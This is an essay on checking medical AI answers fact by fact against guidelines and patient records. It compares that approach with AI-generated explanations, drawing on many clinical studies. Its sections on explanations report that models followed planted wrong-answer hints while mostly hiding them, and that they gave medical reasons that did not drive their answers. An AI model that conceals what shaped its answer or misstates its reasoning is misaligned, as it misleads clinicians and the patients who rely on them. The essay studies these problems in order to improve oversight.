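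For an answer with seven facts, this means one or two will usually have a first passage that isn't the best one. The verdict may still be right, because GPT-4o was given all seven passages before it produced the verdict. But a doctor who opens a passage that doesn't address the fact can't use it to confirm the verdict, and has to check the second and third choices or search the guideline.

The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone, which makes it slower and more expensive. Most of the extra tokens come from step 3. GPT-4o reads seven passages of 512 tokens each, or about 3,600 tokens, to write the original answer. To check seven facts, it reads seven passages for each fact, or about 25,000 tokens, before any rewriting. A tumor board case with 13 facts needs nearly 47,000.

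Storing verdicts and reusing them can save money. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers checked its claims against medical sources during training. Their system first looks for an earlier claim with identical wording, then for one whose vector indicates the same meaning, and searches for new evidence only if it finds neither. Hospitals could also reuse verdicts, because the same guideline rules apply to many patients.

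Matching statements by meaning is risky for treatment advice, though. "ADT should last six months in intermediate-risk disease" and "ADT should last six months in high-risk disease" differ by one word, and their vectors are probably very close. If the system reused the first verdict for the second statement, it would mark a dangerous error TRUE. Reusing verdicts only for exact matches avoids this but saves fewer checks. In either case, the system must discard stored verdicts when the guideline changes.

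### Checking against the patient's record

A guideline can't confirm what happened to a particular patient. VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, checks text against the patient's own health record. The final paper appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025.

VeriFact splits both the text being checked and the patient's notes into short statements. It stores those from the notes with their date and note type, and retrieves the most relevant ones for each statement in the text. A language model then labels each statement in the text Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. In one example, an AI-written summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. The notes recorded that doctors had intubated him for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the statement Not Supported and gave that as the reason.

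The third verdict, Not Addressed, would suit the statement about the full bladder, which the Munich system has to label TRUE or FALSE. VeriFact often chose Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed. When Chung and colleagues merged these two verdicts, agreement with clinicians on human-written summaries rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%. VeriFact was fairly good at identifying statements that the record didn't support, but worse at distinguishing those the record contradicted from those it didn't address.

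The amount of evidence mattered more than any other setting. Agreement rose as VeriFact retrieved more facts and was still rising at 50, the most the hardware could handle. Seven passages worked best in Munich, but they were long, and 50 one-sentence facts may well contain less text. VeriFact also did better when it searched the patient's whole record instead of only the current hospital stay, and when a second model re-sorted the search results by relevance.

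### Who should do the checking

In the Munich system, GPT-4o writes the answer and then judges it. VeriFact also used a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write its summaries and check them. Using one model for both steps is convenient, but a model that gets a rule wrong when writing may get it wrong again when checking.

*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) shows how checking each fact can miss a contradiction. GPT-4o was asked to advise an invented patient who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a fetus. Its answer included both advice to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test and advice to stop immediately. Three pharmacists thought she should stop immediately. GPT-4o then checked its own answer, found 13 claims and labeled all of them true. It also missed the contradiction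 when separately prompted to look for contradictions.

Checking the same answer with OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, did not solve the problem, because that model also called 13 claims true. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 separate medical statements, half of which were false. So it could judge clear statements by themselves but missed a conflict within its own advice. Atomic fact-checking has a similar weakness because it checks each statement alone, so it could find a passage that seems to support each of two conflicting statements.

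In Vladika and colleagues' comparison of models, OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest hallucination rate, 11%, and caught only 33% of wrong facts when checking its own answers. About 15% of its TRUE marks were wrong. MedGemma 27B caught 83% of wrong facts, and its share of wrong TRUE marks was close to GPT-4o's. Letting a weak model check itself therefore combines many errors with poor detection. The comparison doesn't show whether a different checker would have done better, because no model judged another's answers.

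Zhang and colleagues used one model to judge whether quotes from guidelines supported claims by 14 models, including itself. To check whether the judge favored its own claims, they repeated the judgments with two other models and found no sign that it did. On a sample of 70 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a blinded physician found no bias toward AI-written diagnoses over human ones, though with only 37 patients a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

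These results are reassuring about favoritism, but they don't rule out shared mistakes. A judge that treats all writers equally can still misread the same guideline sentence the writer misread. A different model might read it correctly. A hospital could test this by planting errors in answers and comparing how many each checker catches.

A separate checker can be small. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes three small medical models trained to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts. Their votes are combined, with more weight given to the models that performed better on each type of verdict. Such models could run inside a hospital, although they may inherit GPT-4.1's mistakes. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* proposes a jury of language models and concludes that it can reliably reproduce experts' judgments on clinical summaries. Repeated votes by one model did little in Munich. A jury of different models may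 help more, because they are less likely to all make the same mistakes. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides verdicts from nine models and from clinicians, which can be used to compare checkers.

People can do this checking instead, but they are slower. The pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes to check one answer, including the search for sources, while GPT-4o took 42 seconds. People also disagree about errors. When at least one of three clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study judged an atomic claim in an AI-written summary Not Supported, average agreement among them was 34%. Including only claims that drew an objection lowers this figure, but it still shows that a second clinician would often have rejected the first one's objection.

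It is probably best to use a checker that didn't write the answer and have the doctor review its work selectively. Reading only the statements marked FALSE would not be enough, because the checker marked 40 errors as TRUE in the tumor board cases. The doctor should also open the passages for the statements that could do the most harm if wrong, such as the choice of drug, the dose and the duration of treatment.

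## What a TRUE mark does and does not tell the reader

In the Munich system, TRUE means that the seven guideline passages retrieved for a statement support it, or that the doctor's own question does. Even if the checker never made a mistake, the doctor would still have to answer the broader question of whether the advice is right for the patient.

TRUE can mean something different in other checkers. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for medical fact verification, includes a simple checker that judges whether a claim is "medically correct in the real world" without seeing any guideline passages. One system could therefore mark a sentence TRUE because a passage supports it, while another marks the same sentence TRUE because of what its model learned in training.

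*Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) proposes that students ask separately whether an AI's claim is true, whether the source supports it, whether it is current and holds in this hospital or country, and whether it applies to this patient. A verdict in atomic fact-checking shows whether the source supports the claim. It is also some evidence of whether the claim is true, since guidelines are usually right. Whether the claim is current and holds locally depends on which guideline the hospital loaded, and whether it applies depends on the patient.

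### When a supported statement is still wrong

The guideline may be out of date. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 patients whose cases a German tumor board discussed between January 2025 and January 2026. The German stomach cancer guideline, previously last revised in 2019, got new versions in May and October 2025, so the researchers had to look up which version was in force on the day of each meeting. If a hospital had loaded the 2019 version and never updated it, its checker would have marked superseded advice TRUE and might have marked newer, better advice FALSE.

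Guidelines can also disagree. Suppose another medical society accepted 18 months of hormone therapy for the man with prostate cancer. The statement "ADT should last 18 months" would then be TRUE in a hospital that used that society's guideline and FALSE in one that used the European guideline, which recommends two to three years. In a hospital that loaded both, the verdict might depend on which passage the search ranked higher. Krollmann and colleagues compared ChatGPT's advice with German, European and American guidelines and found broadly similar rates of agreement, but the guidelines could still give different advice for a particular patient.

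Sometimes the guideline doesn't cover the subject, as with the full bladder, and sometimes it does but the search missed the passage. Finding no support in seven passages doesn't rule out support elsewhere in the guideline. *Med-V1* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when checking claims in guidelines against the abstracts of the articles cited for them. It added a "not enough information" category because the evidence for a claim might be in the full article but not in the abstract.

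Finally, the passage may concern a different group of patients. Farrow and colleagues planted overgeneralizations, among other errors, in AI answers. In their example, a study shows that a drug can help people with severe depression that has resisted other treatments, and the AI concludes that the drug is effective for depression. A passage about the study would contain the claim's key words, so a careless checker could accept it as support for the broader claim.

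### More than two verdicts

With only TRUE and FALSE, the system needs a rule for statements that the guideline doesn't cover. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written medical guidelines, uses a prompt that returns FALSE when the reference doesn't mention or support the specific claim. Under this rule, the instruction about the full bladder is FALSE, and a doctor who takes that to mean the instruction is wrong might cancel a sensible precaution. The opposite rule, TRUE unless something contradicts the statement, would mark the instruction TRUE, but it would also mark as TRUE anything the AI invented on a subject the guideline leaves out.

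Colson and Ballard use six verdicts: directly supported, supported with qualification, extrapolatory, contradicted, not addressed, and source unavailable. Applied to the prostate cancer case, their scale separates statements that the two-way scale lumps together:

| Statement | Two-way verdict | Six-way verdict | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with high-risk localized disease who have radiotherapy should also have ADT. | TRUE | Directly supported | Accept the rule |
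| This patient should have radiotherapy with ADT. | Probably TRUE | Extrapolatory, since the guideline contains nothing about this man | Check that he is fit for both and wants them |
| In high-risk localized disease, ADT alongside radiotherapy should last six months. | FALSE | Contradicted | Change the duration |
| The patient should have a full bladder at each radiotherapy session. | FALSE | Not addressed | Ask the radiotherapy department |

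How partly supported claims are counted can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models back up their claims with quotes from guidelines, then judged each claim fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. Claude Opus 5's quotes at least partially supported 97.7% of all its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. If the only verdicts were "supported" and "not supported", the same answers could score 98% or 37%, depending on whether partly supported claims counted as supported.

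When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections the model had read, they found better quotes for many of the claims, and the share with full support rose to 85.1%. The low initial figure therefore doesn't mean that most of the claims were wrong, and a "partly supported" verdict may reflect a badly chosen passage. Splitting should make this verdict rarer, because a small statement has fewer details that can lack support.

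Longer scales have their own problems. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among false, mostly false, half-true, true and uncertain, but two careful doctors may disagree about how much error separates a mostly false statement from a half-true one. "Not addressed" is easier to define, although VeriFact often confused it with "Not Supported". This label is probably the most useful single addition to the basic format, because the doctor then knows to look elsewhere instead of suspecting that the AI made a mistake.

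### The case against true-or-false verdicts

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that medicine is a poor fit for any system that takes in a claim and returns a verdict. To estimate an upper limit on how well software could do this job, they had five clinical experts judge health claims from Reddit, each shown in its original post. Software retrieved ten summaries of randomized trials for every claim. The experts rated each trial's relevance, then chose one of six labels for the claim: supports, partially supports, inconclusive, partially refutes, refutes, or no relevant abstracts.

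In the final round, all five experts judged the same five claims. In 20 of the 25 judgments, they found no relevant trial. Their agreement on the labels was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, although the team had revised the instructions between rounds and met for four hours to discuss disagreements. When the experts could add their own clinical experience, kappa fell to −0.18, which is worse than chance.

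Joseph and colleagues identify three causes:

- **Missing evidence.** One claim concerned grapefruit and oxcarbazepine, an epilepsy drug. No trial has tested the combination, and such a trial may not be feasible.
- **Vague claims.** Someone with ADHD wrote that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle". The experts disagreed about what that meant. The writer's real worry was that their ADHD medication seemed to stop working for part of each menstrual cycle, so even a correct verdict on herbs would not have helped them.
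- **Different views of how serious an error is.** If pineapple juice eases sinus trouble, but slowly, then the claim that it works within days is technically false. One expert could call this a minor inaccuracy and another a harmful falsehood.

The experts often gave similar reasons for different labels, and in discussion they tended to accept each other's explanations. Joseph and colleagues therefore want fact-checking to work more like a conversation with a doctor. The system would prompt users to clarify what they mean, present more than one expert view, and give no verdict when it has no evidence.

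A defender of atomic fact-checking can reply that a fixed guideline makes the question much narrower. The guideline panel has already weighed the trials, and has often made a recommendation even where trial evidence is limited. An AI that answers from the guideline will also tend to use its terms, such as "high-risk localized disease", which has a definition, unlike "regulating the cycle". The checker only has to compare two pieces of text, and the physicians who reviewed such verdicts for Vladika and colleagues usually agreed, though mostly on facts that were correct. The Reddit study was also very small, and its experts could use only trial summaries selected by software.

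I find this reply convincing for guideline rules.

It is weaker for the tumor board cases, where the guideline had no ready answer. The marks also still don't show how serious an error is. If the guideline recommends two to three years of hormone therapy, "22 months" and "six months" are both marked FALSE, though only six months is likely to put the patient at serious risk. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* raises a similar objection to VeriFact, which has no built-in way to tell which facts matter most for a patient's care.

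### What the answer leaves out

A checker can only mark statements that the AI made. Suppose the system corrects the duration for the man with prostate cancer and drops the instruction about his bladder. All four remaining facts are marked TRUE. But hormone therapy causes bone loss, and the answer contains no plan to check or protect his bones. The correction makes this omission more serious, because he will now have hormone therapy for at least two years instead of six months.

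Researchers describe the difference with two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct items in the answer}}{\text{all items in the answer}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{needed items in the answer}}{\text{all needed items}}$$

Precision here refers to the AI's answer, not to the checker's FALSE marks as in the previous section. If the needed items are radiotherapy, hormone therapy, its duration and a plan for his bones, the corrected answer has a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%. An answer that contained only "The patient has a grade group 4 tumor" would also have a precision of 100%, but its recall would be zero.

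Omissions may be the larger danger. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 100 cases built from physicians' real requests for specialist advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how far the benefit outweighed the harm, so the study could count needed actions that an AI left out as well as harmful ones it recommended. Depending on the model, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The share may differ for cancer treatment plans, but if it were similar, even a perfect fact-checker would leave most of the severe errors unmarked.

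One remedy is to ask the AI for a more complete answer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, prompts that did this improved the answers of the general-purpose models but worsened those of the specialized clinical tools, which use RAG.

Another is a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Wu and colleagues' lists are thorough, but specialists can't write one for every new patient. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that builds checklists from retrieved medical texts by prompting a model to extract "if X, then Y" rules, prohibitions and emergency warnings along with ordinary facts. A hospital could build a checklist this way once for each common situation in a guideline, have a specialist correct it, and compare every answer with it.

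A third option is a separate model that checks only for omissions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) includes a prompt for an "OmissionDetector", which lists what is missing from an answer and rates each item by level of harm and degree of confidence. The instructions cover even the smallest omission that could cause very slight harm. That could produce a long list for a busy doctor, so a clinical system would probably need to show only the serious items.

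Checklists can't replace verdicts on individual facts, because nobody can list every possible error in advance. Farrow and colleagues tested how often the checklists of three medical benchmarks gave an original answer a higher score than a copy with a planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.599. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the hardest errors to catch. A fact-checker with the right passage has a good chance of finding those errors, so a system that uses both methods should miss less than one that uses either alone.

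### The step from the facts to the recommendation

A recommendation can be wrong even when every fact given to support it is true. An 86-year-old man might have the same tumor as the man in the example, but also have severe heart failure. The AI recommends radiotherapy and long-term hormone therapy because his tumor is high-risk and patients with high-risk disease who have radiotherapy should also have long-term hormone therapy. Both of these facts are TRUE, but he may well die of heart failure before the cancer troubles him, and the treatment could make his last years worse.

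Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly fact-by-fact checking handles this kind of problem. They had a language model reorder the events in summaries of books and television episodes so that the retelling implied false causes. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Putting the outing with John first suggests that it provoked the violence.

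FActScore, which checks each atomic fact separately, scored 50.5 at telling the true versions from the misleading ones, where 50 is chance. The same model scored 64.2 when it judged the whole text at once. Splitting the text had removed connections that the model needed. Zheng and colleagues then built a checker that also compares the order of events with the source, and it did over 8% better than existing methods that check small units. Order also matters in treatment, for example when chemotherapy should come before surgery, but their stories are very different from clinical advice.

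A medical system could give the inference a separate verdict. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a checker that labels statements as supported, partial or unsupported, with two more labels for acceptable and excessive speculation. Colson and Ballard's worked example puts the recommendation to start a fictional drug today in its own row. No document can settle that recommendation, so they send it to a supervisor and the patient, who may not want the treatment even if every supporting fact is correct.

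Checking the logic alone would not be enough, because factually correct content can still imply something false (*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, 2026). For the 86-year-old, a useful check would have to determine which facts about him could overturn the recommendation and whether the AI considered them.

### Following the guideline and fitting the case

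Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested these two abilities separately in cancer care. They gave nine models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, two sets of decisions:

| | Guideline decisions | Individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Source | American guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) | Published reports of patients with colorectal cancer |
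| Number of decisions | 1,586 | 419 |
| Correct answer | The next step in the guideline | The treatment the patient's doctors gave |
| Best model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 37% correct | GLM-5.1, 34% correct |
| Decisions that no model got right | 36% | 66% |

A model that did well on one task didn't always do well on the other. GLM-5 came third on the guideline decisions but last on the cases when the researchers scored treatments by drug class. This comparison needs some caution, because the models ranked second to sixth on the guidelines were statistically indistinguishable, and GLM-5 came sixth on the cases when the score required the exact drugs. Case reports also tend to describe unusual patients, so a model that disagreed with the treating doctors may have given good standard advice.

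The models' difficulty in finding the part of a guideline that applies to a patient matters more for fact-checking. Seven of the nine models scored at least 40% when choosing between treatments at one point in a guideline, but the best scores were 14% for moving a patient to another section and 19% for choosing the starting pathway. A model that picks the wrong pathway can still quote that pathway's rules correctly, and a checker could mark each of them TRUE.

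Models also acted before they had the information they needed. In metastatic colorectal cancer, for example, doctors need to know whether the tumor has certain changes in the RAS and BRAF genes before they choose a drug that targets EGFR, a protein that helps some tumors grow. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted too early on about 21% of guideline decisions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Conversely, in 3% to 9% of all decisions, depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the final answer didn't adopt it, often because the model asked for more information instead.

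Human experts also depart from guidelines, sometimes for good reasons. In Krollmann and colleagues' study, the tumor board's recommendation differed from the German guideline in 9 of the 30 cases, as often as ChatGPT's did. Both followed the guideline in 17 cases. The researchers note that a departure may reflect a patient's other illnesses or which treatments are feasible, and that the guideline sometimes allows more than one option. A fact-checker would probably have marked parts of those nine board decisions FALSE, and a reader would need to know the board's reasons to tell which decisions, if any, were mistakes.

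## How the format differs from an explanation

A tumor board that departs from a guideline can tell a colleague why. An AI system can also give reasons for its advice, and researchers have long hoped that these explanations would help doctors decide when to trust it. An explanation describes why the system supposedly reached its output, while a fact-checking verdict shows whether a statement agrees with an outside document.

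### Explanations of the wrong duration

Doctors mostly see four kinds of explanation. A language model can write reasons in prose or lay out its reasoning step by step. Other software highlights the features that most influenced the output, often as a heat map over an image, or shows similar cases. In the invented prostate cancer case, any of these could accompany the AI's mistaken advice to give six months of ADT:

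| Kind of explanation | What the doctor might see | Why it doesn't expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Six months weakens the cancer cells that survive radiation and avoids the bone loss of longer treatment. | The biology is plausible and the side effect is real |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The tumor has not spread, so radiotherapy can cure it. ADT makes radiotherapy work better. Guidelines recommend four to six months. | The last step is true only of intermediate-risk disease |
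| Highlighted features | The words "no spread" and "does not want surgery" stand out in the case description. | Both are good reasons for radiotherapy, but neither affects the duration |
| Similar cases | Three earlier patients had radiotherapy and six months of ADT. | All three had intermediate-risk disease |

Written reasons are especially easy to adapt to a different recommendation. With a few changes, the same text could defend three years of treatment by arguing that cancer cells in a high-grade tumor can survive for a long time, so only prolonged treatment keeps them in check. Readers can tell which duration is right only by checking the guideline.

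Heat maps also have technical problems. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, some change substantially when the image changes slightly, while others highlight a broad region instead of the precise structure a dermatologist would look for.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. They usually test this by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

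Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In a question about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini cited the baby's facial features and a heart defect. Its answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, but not when they removed the small jaw and cleft palate.

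The other 76.7% may still have mattered, because a case can contain several sufficient reasons. If the man with prostate cancer had a PSA of 30, either his PSA or his tumor grade alone would put him in the high-risk group. Removing one would leave the answer unchanged, although both are good reasons. This could also explain why removals changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones in Bolla and colleagues' results. Easy cases may simply contain more clues that support the same answer, though Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models used shortcuts.

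A test with planted hints gives stronger evidence. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models of 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. The medical reasons the models gave therefore often hadn't determined their answers.

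A doctor can give the AI such a hint by accident. If she types that she is planning six months of ADT, the AI may recommend the same duration and justify it with tumor biology. She would then mistake her own assumption for independent support.

Atomic fact-checking doesn't reveal what caused an answer either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be complete and correct even though its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. The format avoids this problem by comparing the advice with a guideline, regardless of how the AI arrived at it. That is enough to catch a wrong duration for this patient, but it doesn't show a hospital whether the AI reached a right answer by a shortcut that will fail on the next unusual case.

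### Persuasive whether right or wrong

Even readers who know that explanations can be unfaithful may find them convincing. *Nature Medicine* published a large study of this effect in August 2026. The figures below come from its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main results for the journal version.

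In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the lesion was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged each one with and without an AI that was right ten times out of 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

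| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The display that helped people most when the AI was right also hurt them most when it was wrong, which suggests that they deferred to the AI more. If explanations had helped people recognize the AI's mistakes, the losses in the last column would have shrunk.

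Average accuracy can hide this. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability $p$, the explanation raises average accuracy when

$$4.8p > 6.5(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{6.5}{4.8+6.5} \approx 0.58$$

If these effects stay the same, an explanation would improve average accuracy for any AI that is right more than 58% of the time, even though it would make people worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes. The explanation would therefore look successful in a study that reports only average accuracy.

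The written explanations also didn't describe how the predictions were made. A separate image model classified the lesions, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote reasons to match. When the image model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match, which sounded reasonable because asymmetry is a real warning sign.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy.

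In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, and 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But the physicians were also so rarely right on their own that bad advice could change few correct answers. An oncologist who usually knows the right duration has more correct answers that bad advice could change.

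Written explanations helped the physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This matters even if the explanation doesn't make a doctor's first answer more accurate, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can look something up.

An earlier, much smaller study found that clinicians were less accurate when the AI gave some kinds of added explanation. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians judged breast images in sets of ten. The AI first gave only a diagnosis, then added probabilities, then the tumor's location, and finally the location with areas of high and low confidence marked. Clinicians were right about 74% of the time with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy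 was about seven percentage points lower once the display included the location. Their trust in the AI did not change significantly.

All 28 participants saw the displays in the same order, so fatigue or a harder set of images may have caused the drop. Still, trust ratings alone would not have revealed the drop. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) lists trust among the outcomes that researchers measure most often.

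### Whether the reader can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. A line drawn from the entrance to the exit would let a person check this in seconds, while a heat map of the corners that influenced the AI's answer would not help.

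Their goal is for a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. If the AI is right with probability $a$ and the person alone with probability $h$, a person who can always tell whether the AI is right will be correct with probability

$$a + (1-a)h$$

For example, if an AI chooses the right treatment duration 80% of the time and a doctor does so 70% of the time, perfect verification would raise the doctor's accuracy to 94%. If the doctor instead relies on marks that catch only half of the AI's errors, roughly the sensitivity of the Munich system outside its validation set, accuracy would be 87%, even with no false alarms.

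Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. They also did so in three other comparisons, but in those they did so without explanations too. The pattern fits the theory well, although Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, not patient care.

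The guideline passage next to a TRUE or FALSE mark can meet Fok and Weld's condition, but the mark by itself does not, since it is only a model's output. In their example, an AI names Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that mentions Ulm. That sentence is enough to confirm the answer. A doctor can check "six months" against "two to three years" in the same way, if the passage is the right one and she can see that it covers high-risk disease.

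The recommendation as a whole is harder to verify. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a maze has three exits and the AI picks the one with the shortest path. Drawing that path shows the exit is reachable, but the reader also needs to see the other two paths to know it is the nearest. Similarly, a doctor can confirm every fact about radiotherapy and ADT without learning whether surgery would be better for this man.

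Fok and Weld also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness in a single decision, because an invented reason is harmless if it leads the reader to proof. But a faithful explanation can also be valuable. In the prostate cancer case, the doctor would spot the mistake at once if the explanation showed that the AI had taken the duration from the recommendation for intermediate-risk disease. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose a fatal flaw, such as when software justifies a lung cancer diagnosis by highlighting something outside the lung. They think this is rare because AI systems often make mistakes for credible reasons.

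### What people do with evidence

The study closest to atomic fact-checking in this respect, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), tested lay people on general claims. The 208 online participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also got reasons for the verdict, another got reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict, which was wrong half the time, or do more research.

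Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect either rate. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of decisions, more often than any other information, and all but three opened at least one document.

Explanations led people to read less of the evidence. In the group without them, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. Some readers apparently treated the explanation as a summary. This saves time when the explanation is accurate, but a doctor who does the same with AI advice may never open a passage that contradicts the advice.

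The results offer only tentative support for putting evidence beside a verdict. Every group could open the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents helped. Even with the evidence one click away, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. They also had up to five minutes per claim, more than most doctors could spend on each atomic fact.

### What explanations do better

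The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each, for 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

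The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of the group without AI and 7.2 points ahead of the group with the brief diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. The group's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, which also excluded cases where the AI's help may have mattered most.

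Spitzer and colleagues conclude that detailed reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong advice only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 31% with the brief diagnosis and 80% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning therefore helped them reject mistakes much more than the list did, but no more than the brief diagnosis. Radiologists were also about as likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was flawed (94%) as when it was sound (91%).

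*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported a smaller benefit among 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

Explanations can also contain what a list of facts tends to lose. A good explanation of the corrected prostate cancer advice might be:

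> Two to three years of ADT is recommended for high-risk disease. It can weaken his bones, but he is otherwise healthy and can expect to live well over ten years, so the better chance of survival is probably worth that risk. If the side effects become too hard on him, he may reasonably want to discuss stopping early.

This explanation weighs a benefit against a harm, relates both to the patient, and suggests what could change the plan. Splitting it into atomic facts would probably lose the word "so", which links the reasons to the conclusion.

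But uncertainty is hard to convey in prose. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants found the reasons for the AI's uncertainty contradictory and confusing, and participants did not reject wrong verdicts significantly more often with those reasons than with the other displays.

### Combining the two

A system could show an explanation and check the facts inside it. It would split the explanation along with the recommendation, give verdicts on the statements that a document can settle, and leave the judgments unmarked:

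| Statement from the explanation | Verdict | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| In high-risk localized disease, ADT alongside radiotherapy should last two to three years. | TRUE | The guideline |
| The patient is otherwise healthy and can expect to live well over ten years. | TRUE | The doctor's case description |
| For this patient, the better chance of survival is probably worth the side effects. | None: judgment | The doctor and the patient |

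The same process would turn "Six months is enough" in the AI's original explanation into a separate statement about high-risk disease, which a checker with the right passage could mark FALSE. The fluent sentence about side effects would no longer hide the wrong number. Without the "judgment" label, a reader could assume that the TRUE marks above it also apply to the conclusion.

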